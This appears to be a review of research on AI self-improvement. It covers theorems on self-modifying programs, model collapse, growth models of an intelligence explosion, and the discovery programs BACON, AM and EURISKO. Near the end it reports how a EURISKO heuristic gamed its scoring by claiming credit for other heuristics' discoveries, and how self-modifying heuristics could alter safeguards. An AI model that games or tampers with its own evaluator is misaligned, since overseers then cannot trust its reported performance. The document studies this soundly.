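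Trusting one's future beliefs also differs slightly from approving a successor that acts. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for agents that choose actions by expected utility, and examine when they would keep their decision rules over time. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that programs that estimate quantities from incomplete arguments might also be able to trust themselves, but nobody yet has a clear design for such a program.

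### Whether a self-improver must understand itself

The mathematician John von Neumann believed that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build ones that are equally or more complex. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a similar "introspection threshold" for AI. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without outside help only if it contains a description of itself and can use that description to simulate itself.

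In one model, a program reads its own code, simulates it for a limited number of steps, judges the result and outputs a modified version, which then does the same. A proof shows that such a program can eventually turn into any other program, so no part of its code, including any safety rule, is permanently safe from change. But it can equally turn into a worse program. The proof works by stepping through all possible texts in order and accepting every one, so it doesn't show whether the program would improve.

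Zhang and colleagues also prove a converse, that a program that can work out and make any change to itself must contain a complete description of itself, unless something outside supplies one. They argue that current language models fall short of this because there is no established evidence that a deployed model can read and control its own weights (the numbers it has learned), which are far too numerous to fit into the text it can process at once.

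The proviso matters because an AI company stores its models' weights and training code in files, so an AI agent with access to them gets its self-description from outside. The agent may not even need a self-description. Engineers have built better and better AI without a complete description of their own brains, and an AI that writes training code for its successor could do the same. The theorem therefore applies to a program that has complete control over itself and receives nothing from outside. It leaves open whether the less restricted process inside an AI company can keep producing improvements.

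### Learning from one's own output

None of these theorems involves learning from data, which is how modern AI systems get most of their abilities. Learning systems could form a loop in which each model produces the training data for the next, but this tends to fail without any selection.

A statistician could measure the heights of 100 people, fit a bell curve to them, draw 100 simulated heights from it, fit a new curve to those, and so on. The variance (a measure of spread) of the fitted curve would shrink by an average of 1% per round, because a sample is on average slightly less spread out around its own mean than the population is around the true mean. After 100 rounds, the variance would average about 37% of its original value. Very tall and very short heights would disappear from the data first.

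Shumailov and colleagues called this degeneration "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They analysed simple cases like the bell curve mathematically and found a similar decline in a small language model trained repeatedly on its own text. The result depends on each generation's data largely replacing the earlier data. AI companies can keep their old data and have little reason to replace it.

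*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compares replacing old data with synthetic data and keeping both. It does this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If synthetic data replaces the old data, the error caused by noise grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If synthetic data is added to the old data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its value with real data alone, no matter how many rounds there are. This limit prevents collapse, at least for linear regression, but it does not mean that the model improves. Zhang and colleagues report a further finding by Dohmatob and colleagues, that even a small share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping.

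The next model can be better than the last only if something picks out the good outputs. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and a checker passes 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 32 right and 12 wrong ones pass, so 73% of the answers kept for training are right. If the checker passed right and wrong answers equally often, the figure would stay at 40%. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song and colleagues use the model as its own checker and call the improvement from such filtering the generation-verification gap.

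They found that the gap, relative to the room left for improvement, tended to be larger in models whose initial training used more computing power. There was little gap on factual questions, presumably because a model that lacks a fact can't use it to check answers either. The gap also shrank to almost nothing within a few rounds of self-training. One likely reason is that the model and its checker make the same mistakes. If the checker rates a wrong answer highest on a tenth of the questions, more rounds will make the model more likely to give those wrong answers, and its score can't rise above about 90%.

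A model can avoid this ceiling by using a checker outside itself, which helps explain why self-training works better in mathematics and programming than elsewhere. Model collapse is therefore a weaker argument against self-improvement in those fields. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could also overcome a shortage of training data by learning from interacting with simulations and the real world.

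### Judging new ideas

The checker may also be unable to recognise an idea's value until long after someone thinks of it. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, argue that AI faces a "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts, and a "verifier gap", the difficulty of telling which are worth keeping. They give some precise definitions but prove no theorem about what AI can do.

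Cao and Yang require a new concept to shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more, in total, than the length of its definition, and to bring some tasks within reach for the first time. Suppose ten tasks each have a 40-bit solution that contains the same 25-bit fragment. Defining the fragment once takes 25 bits, and replacing it with a 5-bit name shortens each solution to 20 bits, so the total falls from 400 bits to 225. Levin search's overhead on each task would drop from a factor of about a trillion to about a million. Cao and Yang note that the program DreamCoder already builds a library of reusable fragments this way, but only for narrow kinds of programming task chosen by people.

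The verifier gap is harder to close. For example, later theories and technologies showed the value of entropy, but nobody could have used them to test the concept when it was new. An evaluator that scores ideas only on current tasks would undervalue such a concept and might discard it.

In July 2026, Cao and Yang wrote that no current system invents concepts without guidance from its training data. But AI systems have proved difficult theorems, including the fluid-flow theorem that Genewein and colleagues mention. A proof like that may well need new concepts, so the vocabulary gap could be narrower than Cao and Yang thought. The proof is weaker evidence about the verifier gap, because people had chosen the question and a proof checker could judge the answer.

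## Growth models: when a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

A growth model describes how fast a system improves itself, not how it does so. Ray Solomonoff, who pointed out that programs can reuse parts of earlier solutions, also built one of the first such models of AI. In 1985, computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, thanks to a few thousand computer scientists. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen once machines could do the same work.

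Call the size of the computer science community c, counting both people and machines, and the computing power per dollar x. Both equal 1 at the start. Solomonoff's two equations are:

- yearly increase in c = R × x, where R is the yearly spending on artificial computer scientists
- yearly growth rate of x = 0.173 × c, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1

Cheaper computing buys more artificial scientists, who then make computing even cheaper. For any R above zero, c goes to infinity in a finite time, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If each year's budget would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, that point is about 11 years away. By these equations, the community takes over five years to double and almost ten to reach ten times its original size, but it passes 100 times that size only about six weeks before the infinity point.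 A budget ten times as large would shorten the wait to less than five years, and one a tenth as large would lengthen it to more than 21.

Solomonoff warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. The most doubtful assumption is in the equation for x, which implies that a community of fixed size would double computing power per dollar every four years forever, but the chip industry has needed more and more researchers to keep up its pace.

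### The exponent p

Many recent models allow for this difficulty by starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, such as when two teams unknowingly run the same experiment. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast if λ is 1, but only about 1.5 times as fast if λ is 0.6.

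The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β. At a β of 0.4, a team that once improved efficiency by 10% a year would manage 7.6% after one doubling and 5.7% after two. So if people do all the research, growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps increasing.

AI that can do research changes this, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If C is the available computing power, research labour is L = C × A, and Jones's equation becomes:

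rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = k × A^p

Here k is δ × C^λ, which stays constant if nobody adds computers, and the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if p is above 1.

Economists often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research. If research effort grows at a steady percentage rate, A doubles r times whenever cumulative effort doubles. At an r of 1.5, a doubling of AI research labour leads to one and a half doublings of efficiency, which in turn supply one and a half doublings of labour. At 0.75, each round brings less than it took to produce. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p.)

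Suppose that A starts at 1, k is 0.5 per year and λ is 0.6. Three values of β then lead to very different futures:

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent p | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Returns to research r | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A after t years | (1 − 0.1t)^−5 | e^(0.5t) | (1 + 0.1t)^5 |
| Year 2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Year 5 | 32 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Year 9 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| Year 10 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

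With p at 1.2, the first doubling takes 1.29 years and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly ten years. With p at 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years. With p at 0.8, the first doubling takes 1.49 years and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. The growth rate falls, but A never reaches a ceiling, and in year 10 it's still growing at 25% a year.

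Even when p is above 1, A can take a long time to become infinite. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives an upper limit of A₀^(1 − p)/(k(p − 1)) years, where A₀ is the starting value of A. With the k and starting value used in the table, the limit is five years for p = 1.4, ten for p = 1.2 and 200 for p = 1.01. More computers bring the date forward by raising k, but they do not change p. Doubling the number of computers at the start would move the date in the table from year 10 to between years 6 and 7.

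### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In models of this form, growth that outruns every exponential always reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. Let f(A) be the rate of improvement at level A, whatever its form. Climbing a small step dA takes dA/f(A) years, so the time needed to climb from A₀ to infinity is

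t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

When f(A) is always positive, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which it goes to infinity, if and only if this integral is finite. The integral is the ten years in the table for f(A) = 0.5 × A^1.2 starting at A = 1, and it is infinite for f(A) = 0.5 × A.

Functions such as A × log A lie in between. At this rate of improvement, successive doublings take time roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times shrink toward zero, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but their sum is infinite, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. Ord suggests that such growth could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. The total rate of improvement would then be proportional to A × log A. Any noticeable increase in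 the difficulty of finding ideas would prevent this growth, so on its own it is more a curiosity than a likely outcome.

This kind of growth becomes much more likely once the model accounts for the time each round of the loop takes. The equations so far assume that an improvement in A speeds up research immediately, but an AI company must first train and test a new model. Suppose that in the example with p = 1.2, the AI researchers benefit from their improvements only once a year. Then A rises from 1 to 1.5, 2.3, 3.7 and so on, and in year 10 it is about 370 instead of infinite. Larger gains per round would raise this figure but could not make it infinite, because ten finite steps have a finite sum. The growth is still faster than the exponential growth at p = 1, which would bring A to only 58 with the same yearly rounds.

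A vertical asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, A goes to infinity on a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their total is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if A is multiplied by 2^A in every round. If the nth round instead takes the slightly shorter time of 1/n^1.01, the total is finite, and there is an asymptote even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

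The roboticist Hans Moravec had found a similar threshold for machines that design faster machines. If successive generations run at 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the original speed, and each designs its successor in proportionally less time, the total design time grows without limit. If they run at 1, 4, 9 and 16 times the original speed, and the first design takes a year, infinitely many generations fit into about 20 months.

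In practice, the time between AI generations probably has a minimum. Ord notes that feedback loops in AI development take anywhere from seconds to decades. An AI needs only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the code that gives a language model tools and memory. Developing a better way to train the underlying model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements unless the slower loops keep producing improvements too.

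Ord thinks one plausible course begins with exponential progress at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, then levels off as the AI nears some ceiling. The middle phase could be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense without any singularity.

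Accelerating growth would be easy to misread while it was happening. If an AI's capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, someone who assumed that the growth rate was proportional to a power of capability would infer that capability was approaching infinity. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and would never become infinite.

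### When more copies are not enough

Setting L equal to C × A also assumes that enough copies of a weak AI researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord likewise calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that an explosion of intelligence still needs to be modelled. Ord adds that the result may set a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

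Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per unit of computing. If research needs these tasks in fixed proportions, the tasks left to people limit the speed of research in the way Thorstad described, however efficient the AI is. Halving the human share from 10% to 5% raises the maximum speed from 10 to 20 times that of people alone. But greater capability without greater efficiency only spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

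Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and self-sustaining acceleration requires both to be above 1. In Tadepalli's equations, this can happen even though people always keep some of the tasks, provided their share shrinks fast enough. But the model covers only the computers that run AI researchers, so we cannot tell from it whether a shortage of computers for experiments or for training new models would stop the process.

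### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues developed a method for analyzing any number of feedback loops and bottlenecks. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it affects. Each arrow has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by one percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it, and the total feedback is the sum over all loops. If the total is above 1, algorithmic efficiency accelerates on its own, while below 1 progress slows unless outside inputs grow.

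The basic model has two loops. Efficiency affects further improvement directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and also by increasing AI labour, with an elasticity of 1 × λ. The sum is 1 + λ − β, which is p again. In the accelerating example, each loop contributes 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Suppose instead that a 1% rise in efficiency adds only 0.5% to useful AI labour, because too few people are available to check the results. The labour loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the total falls to 0.9, and growth no longer accelerates.

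The elasticities can also change as progress continues. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Halving its time saves 25 hours, but halving it again saves only 12.5, so each doubling of its efficiency adds less to the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration that stalls because some parts of the work have not been improved by AI. A spurt can also end because a process is close to its maximum efficiency. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where results are easy to check, as in making an existing model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model.

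Even a lasting acceleration could be limited to the capabilities that help AI find better algorithms, since the feedback loop requires only those. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish them from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy, which may depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. In that case, AI could keep getting better at speeding up its own training while its ability to run a hospital hardly changed. The boundary is probably less sharp than this, because skills that help improve algorithms are also useful in mathematics and in programming generally.

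### Delays, and loops between organisations

Burtsev also accounts for improvements that never make it into the next system. An AI may propose a better training method that nobody has time to test, or that fails at full scale. The reproduction number, Burtsev's ratio of feedback to growing difficulty, includes only the feedback that reaches the next system. If all of it does, and feedback works only through the number of AI researchers, the ratio is λ/β, which equals r.

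A delay between an improvement and its effect on research limits the speed of amplification but does not change the threshold of 1. If the delay is six months and the reproduction number is 1.5, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, or 2.25 a year, however many researchers and computers the company adds. Shortening the delay to three months raises the limit to about fivefold a year. With a reproduction number of 1.05 and a six-month delay, the effect would take at least seven years to double, and observers could easily miss it.

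Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback with a six-month delay, assuming that research gets steadily harder and eventually reaches a limit. AGI here means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, and ASI means much better performance on the same tasks.

| Feedback strength | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
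| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and their pattern is more informative than the dates. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and set the other values without direct measurements. Feedback far too weak to amplify itself still brings ASI forward by about 22 years. In the row with a strength of 3, the reproduction number barely exceeds 1 and falls back below it before AGI arrives, yet the wait for AGI is about half as long as without feedback.

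Feedback can also pass between organisations, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 of a further improvement at the same company and 0.5 at the other. Neither company could sustain amplification alone, but together they turn each improvement into 1.1 more. The process would appear to be fading if feedback were measured only within each company. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the gap between AGI and ASI is 2.8 years for three organisations that exchange openly and 6.1 years for more secretive laboratories, even though the open group puts in less effort. Again, these figures depend on assumed strengths of exchange, which nobody has measured.

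### Loops through the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sectors of the economy. In a technological loop, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in another. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which then speed up software research. In an economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

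Their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, produces a singularity within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent this result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The simulation usefully shows how little automation outside software could be needed. But it assumes that AI has already fully automated software research, which is one of the main things in dispute. Its singularity is also a property of the equations. By Ord's argument, a minimum generation time would stop growth from becoming infinite at a finite date, though growth could still be very fast.

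Cunningham and colleagues show how the economic loops add to the others. Better AI earns more money, which buys more computers and data, and these make AI better. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7, buying training computers and data adds 0.2, and buying computers for research adds another 0.2. The total is 1.1, which is enough for acceleration. The acceleration can begin within one company as its revenue grows, long before any effect is visible in the whole economy. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

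In their review of work on the economic effects of advanced AI, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research might not transform growth by itself, but fully automating production would. The difference comes from diminishing returns. Each round of a research loop needs a new discovery, while robot factories can keep building more robot factories without new ideas until land, energy or materials run short.

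### What the models cannot show without measurements

These models can predict whether progress will speed up or fade, but their parameter values must come from elsewhere, and the outcome is very sensitive to them. Early data barely distinguish the cases, as with loops whose successive gains shrink or grow by a tenth. In year 2 of the worked example, A is between 2.5 and 3.1 for all three values of p. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ by much more than this range.

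Even a perfect measurement of the exponent today would not show whether the growth curve has a vertical asymptote, because that depends on the curve's entire future course. An exponent of 1.2 now could fall to 0.8 later. Ord regards a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also look at whether the exponent is changing and how far the generation time can fall. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be easier to measure than most of the other quantities.

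The answer can also depend on the choice of scale. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating p from a company's records, as the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. They claim that this estimate does not depend on details of the capability score, but it does depend on where the score's zero is, which they set at a chosen reference date. Suppose capability A is 1 and grows at 50% a year, so that p is 1. If a company reports A + 9 instead, its score is 10. A 1% rise in the score, to 10.1, means that A has risen to 1.1 and its rate of improvement has risen by 10%. The company would estimate p at 10, although its progress is the same.

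One measure can go to infinity while another only reaches its maximum, as with the two ways of scaling Hutter and Legg's intelligence score. For example, the average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI can complete in half of its attempts, behaves somewhat similarly. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do tasks of the tested kinds at any length, but it might still be poor at other kinds.

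Adding feedback loops can make a model more realistic but not necessarily more reliable, because each loop brings more numbers to measure. The economic loops of Cunningham and colleagues require five more elasticities, such as how much AI capability improves when a company buys more data. Researchers can estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, but applying this estimate to research done by AI assumes that it meets diminishing returns in the same way as human research. With the data available in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively put the loop below the threshold, while about half of Tadepalli's simulations end in an explosion.

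## Early discovery programs: AM, EURISKO and BACON

Three programs from the 1970s and early 1980s are early examples of machine discovery. BACON found physical laws in tables of measurements, AM explored elementary mathematics, and EURISKO was meant to find better ways of making discoveries. AM in particular raised hopes that such discoveries would build on one another. Haase (1987) recalls in *Discovery Systems* that AM seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed.

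### BACON and the search for constants

Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed several versions of BACON, a program that looks for combinations of measured quantities that stay constant. It tries dividing one quantity by another if they rise together, and multiplying them if one rises as the other falls. When a combination is nearly constant, BACON proposes it as a law.

Three planets are enough to show how this leads to Kepler's third law. Let D be a planet's average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, and P the number of years it takes to orbit.

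| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these to get D³/P², which is constant to within about 0.1%. The square of a planet's period is therefore proportional to the cube of its distance.

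*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* describes a version of the program that can treat one result as data for the next search. For a gas at a fixed temperature, it can find that pressure times volume is constant, then compare this constant across temperatures to find a more general law. BACON.3 rediscovered versions of the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law, among others. Its discoveries helped it make further discoveries within a task, but they left its search rules unchanged.

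People had also done much of the work by choosing which quantities to measure. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* describes an experiment in which 14 people received Kepler's two columns of numbers without being told what they represented. Four found the law and a fifth came close, using methods similar to BACON's. The step BACON automated is apparently not very hard once someone has picked the right two columns. The program's data also differed from the data Kepler had.

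### How AM got from sets to prime numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford University. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes the program as a search for interesting concepts and conjectures. It had no table of data or particular problem to solve. It started with 115 concepts, such as sets, equality and ways of combining operations, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each concept had spaces for information such as its definition, examples and estimated worth, and most of these were blank at first.

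The heuristics suggested tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and attached reasons for doing them. AM kept these tasks on an agenda, ranked by a priority score that combined the strength of the reasons with the estimated worth of the concepts. It did the top task, added any new tasks that the results suggested, and repeated the process.

The route to prime numbers shows how a few general rules could lead a long way:

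1. AM looked for pairs of equal sets and found very few. One heuristic recommended loosening any condition that is rarely true, which led to the condition "has the same length as".
2. Another rule looked for a function that gives two collections the same output exactly when they have the same length. The outputs of such a function serve as the whole numbers.
3. AM constructed multiplication from simpler operations. A rule that recommended studying the inverse of any interesting function then led to the divisors of a number.
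4. A further rule recommended looking at extreme cases. No number has zero divisors, and only 1 has exactly one. The numbers with exactly two are the primes.

AM also conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, but it could not prove anything. It picked out numbers with unusually many divisors, the opposite extreme from primes. Lenat had thought these uninteresting, and later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915.

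A typical run took about an hour of computing time. AM defined about 200 new concepts, of which Lenat judged about 130 reasonable to explore and about 25 significant. The rest included the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2, and an operation for combining operations that combine operations. Lenat writes at the start of the thesis that AM found nothing new to mathematics by itself, but in a later chapter he credits it with a couple of new ideas. One, which is of little use, was that any angle up to 180 degrees can be approximated to within a degree by adding two angles whose sizes are prime numbers of degrees.

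Lenat tested how much AM depended on its settings. When he gave every starting concept the same worth, AM made the main discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Picking at random from the top 20 tasks also slowed discovery about threefold. When Lenat added about twenty concepts from plane geometry, the old heuristics led AM to ideas such as similar triangles. These results suggest that AM did not need finely tuned scores and that its heuristics applied to more than one subject. They are weaker evidence about where its success came from, because Lenat had supplied both the concepts and the heuristics.

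The physicist Stephen Wolfram raised this problem when he met Lenat in the early 1980s. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that he responded to the claim that AM had discovered theorems by asking what Lenat had put in and what had come out. Lenat's later account partly supports Wolfram's doubt. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat attached little significance to AM's rediscovery of arithmetic because AM started with the concept of a collection that can contain repeated items, which is a convenient way to represent the inputs to addition and multiplication.

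### Why AM ran dry

AM advanced about two levels, from sets to numbers and then to primes and divisibility. As it moved further from its starting concepts, it had fewer heuristics specific to what it was studying. It had to explore numbers with rules meant for any kind of object, and more of its effort went into dead ends. Lenat concluded that progress stopped because AM could not produce powerful new heuristics.

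The obvious remedy was to treat heuristics as another subject for AM to explore. This failed for years because of how AM represented its concepts. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, argue that this representation also helps explain AM's earlier success. AM defined each mathematical concept by a short Lisp program, and made new concepts by changing or combining these programs. For example, one program tested whether something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" produced a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so small changes to the programs often produced meaningful mathematics.

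The advantage faded as the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. AM could still make changes as fast as before, but fewer of them were meaningful. Suppose a random change has a 90% chance of fitting with each line of a program and must fit with all of them. It would then make sense about 81% of the time in a two-line program, but only about 4% of the time in a 30-line program. The real probabilities are unknown, but Lenat describes this pattern.

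The heuristics were even longer, and many had a condition or an action that took up more than a page of code. Lisp also had no special connection to good heuristics. When AM's methods altered these heuristics, the results were almost always useless or worse. Here, a fixed representation made discovery easy at first and then stopped leading to new discoveries. Cao and Yang's "vocabulary gap" formalizes the same difficulty.

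### EURISKO, whose heuristics could change

Lenat designed EURISKO to overcome this limit. It represented heuristics in the same way as mathematical concepts, so heuristics could examine and alter other heuristics. Lenat also split their long conditions and actions into small parts with distinct purposes, such as printing a result or defining a new concept. This cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, which in the calculation above would raise the share of meaningful changes from about 0.2% to 73%. In practice, Lenat found that the program produced valuable heuristics much more often.

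In one case, EURISKO changed an "and" to an "or" in the conditions of a successful heuristic to make it more general. The new version seemed relevant more often but was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, tested each one part of the time and recorded how well it worked. One rule that survived was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. This is a small example of a program getting better at improving itself, because the new rule affected how EURISKO would make later changes.

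In another experiment, EURISKO worked on elementary mathematics for about 500 hours. It considered about a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful new types of part for describing concepts. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat did not report when each discovery occurred, so it is unclear whether earlier discoveries sped up later ones.

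EURISKO could also alter its own code. It found that one Lisp test for equality was a faster, stricter version of another, and substituted the faster test in parts of its code. Most such changes were useless or introduced errors, but a few were improvements. Its attempts to change the code that controlled its overall search always caused bugs. Partial self-modification was therefore possible by 1983, but it worked best on small pieces of code whose purpose the program had on record.

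### Winning a war game

EURISKO's most famous success was in a tournament for the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of warships, under rules that filled more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 features, most with around ten possible values, so there were roughly 10^50 possible designs. Lenat manually added 146 concepts describing the game. The program then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and looked for rules that explained why one fleet beat another.

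Most players in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire reduced the enemy from 20 ships to 15 and EURISKO's fleet from 96 to 81. After three more exchanges, the enemy had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs.

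EURISKO's fleet won the tournament. The organisers then changed the rules, including the one on repairs, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. A heuristic it had learned in 1981, that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it, helped it quickly design a ship with almost no defences that filled a key role in the new fleet. The organisers later said they would abolish the tournament if EURISKO won a third time, and Lenat withdrew the program.

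Lenat contributed to these wins. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and every morning he went through the results, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded ones that looked good. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and said that neither he nor the program could have won alone. His main contribution was to act as a second evaluator alongside the simulated battles, rather than skill at the game. He told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played *Traveller* by hand.

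EURISKO's discoveries were mostly loopholes. Under the tournament's rules, damage to a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. This was ideal for winning the tournament but useless for designing a real navy. The same search also worked in chip design, where EURISKO found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. But a human expert had chosen the level of detail at which to search, and only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

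### The heuristic that took the credit

EURISKO scored its heuristics partly by the discoveries they led to. One of the first heuristics it generated soon reached a score of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat examined it but could not see why it scored so highly. After monitoring it carefully, he realised that whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers.

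The problem was hard to fix because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually stopped them from changing some of the code, which protected the scoring but meant that EURISKO could no longer modify all of itself. EURISKO also once produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were bad. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first it deleted.

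The credit-taking heuristic is strong evidence for the narrow claim that a system able to change its own evaluator can score higher without making better discoveries, even if it has no intention to cheat.

### What other people could check

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, Lenat's first program, as an example of a wider problem in AI research: people built impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work. In their paper, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they warned that the written theory behind a program may not match its code. The program's success then lends support to a theory that it does not test.

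Lenat acknowledged that AM's listed heuristics did not correspond one to one with pieces of code, and that the program had about 150 separate rules instead of the 243 he had listed. Because some heuristics were combined, he could not easily measure how much each one contributed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

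If Lenat's account is accurate, EURISKO alone shows that a program can modify its own heuristics and produce some useful new ones. His account of how AM stopped making useful discoveries is also somewhat credible, since he had little reason to exaggerate his program's failure. His explanation for that failure is less certain because, as he admitted, he drew it from the same experiences it was meant to explain. EURISKO's improvement after he broke up the heuristics supports his explanation, but he had changed many other things over the same six years. A better test would have compared the program with and without the new representation, and with its heuristics either fixed or free to change.

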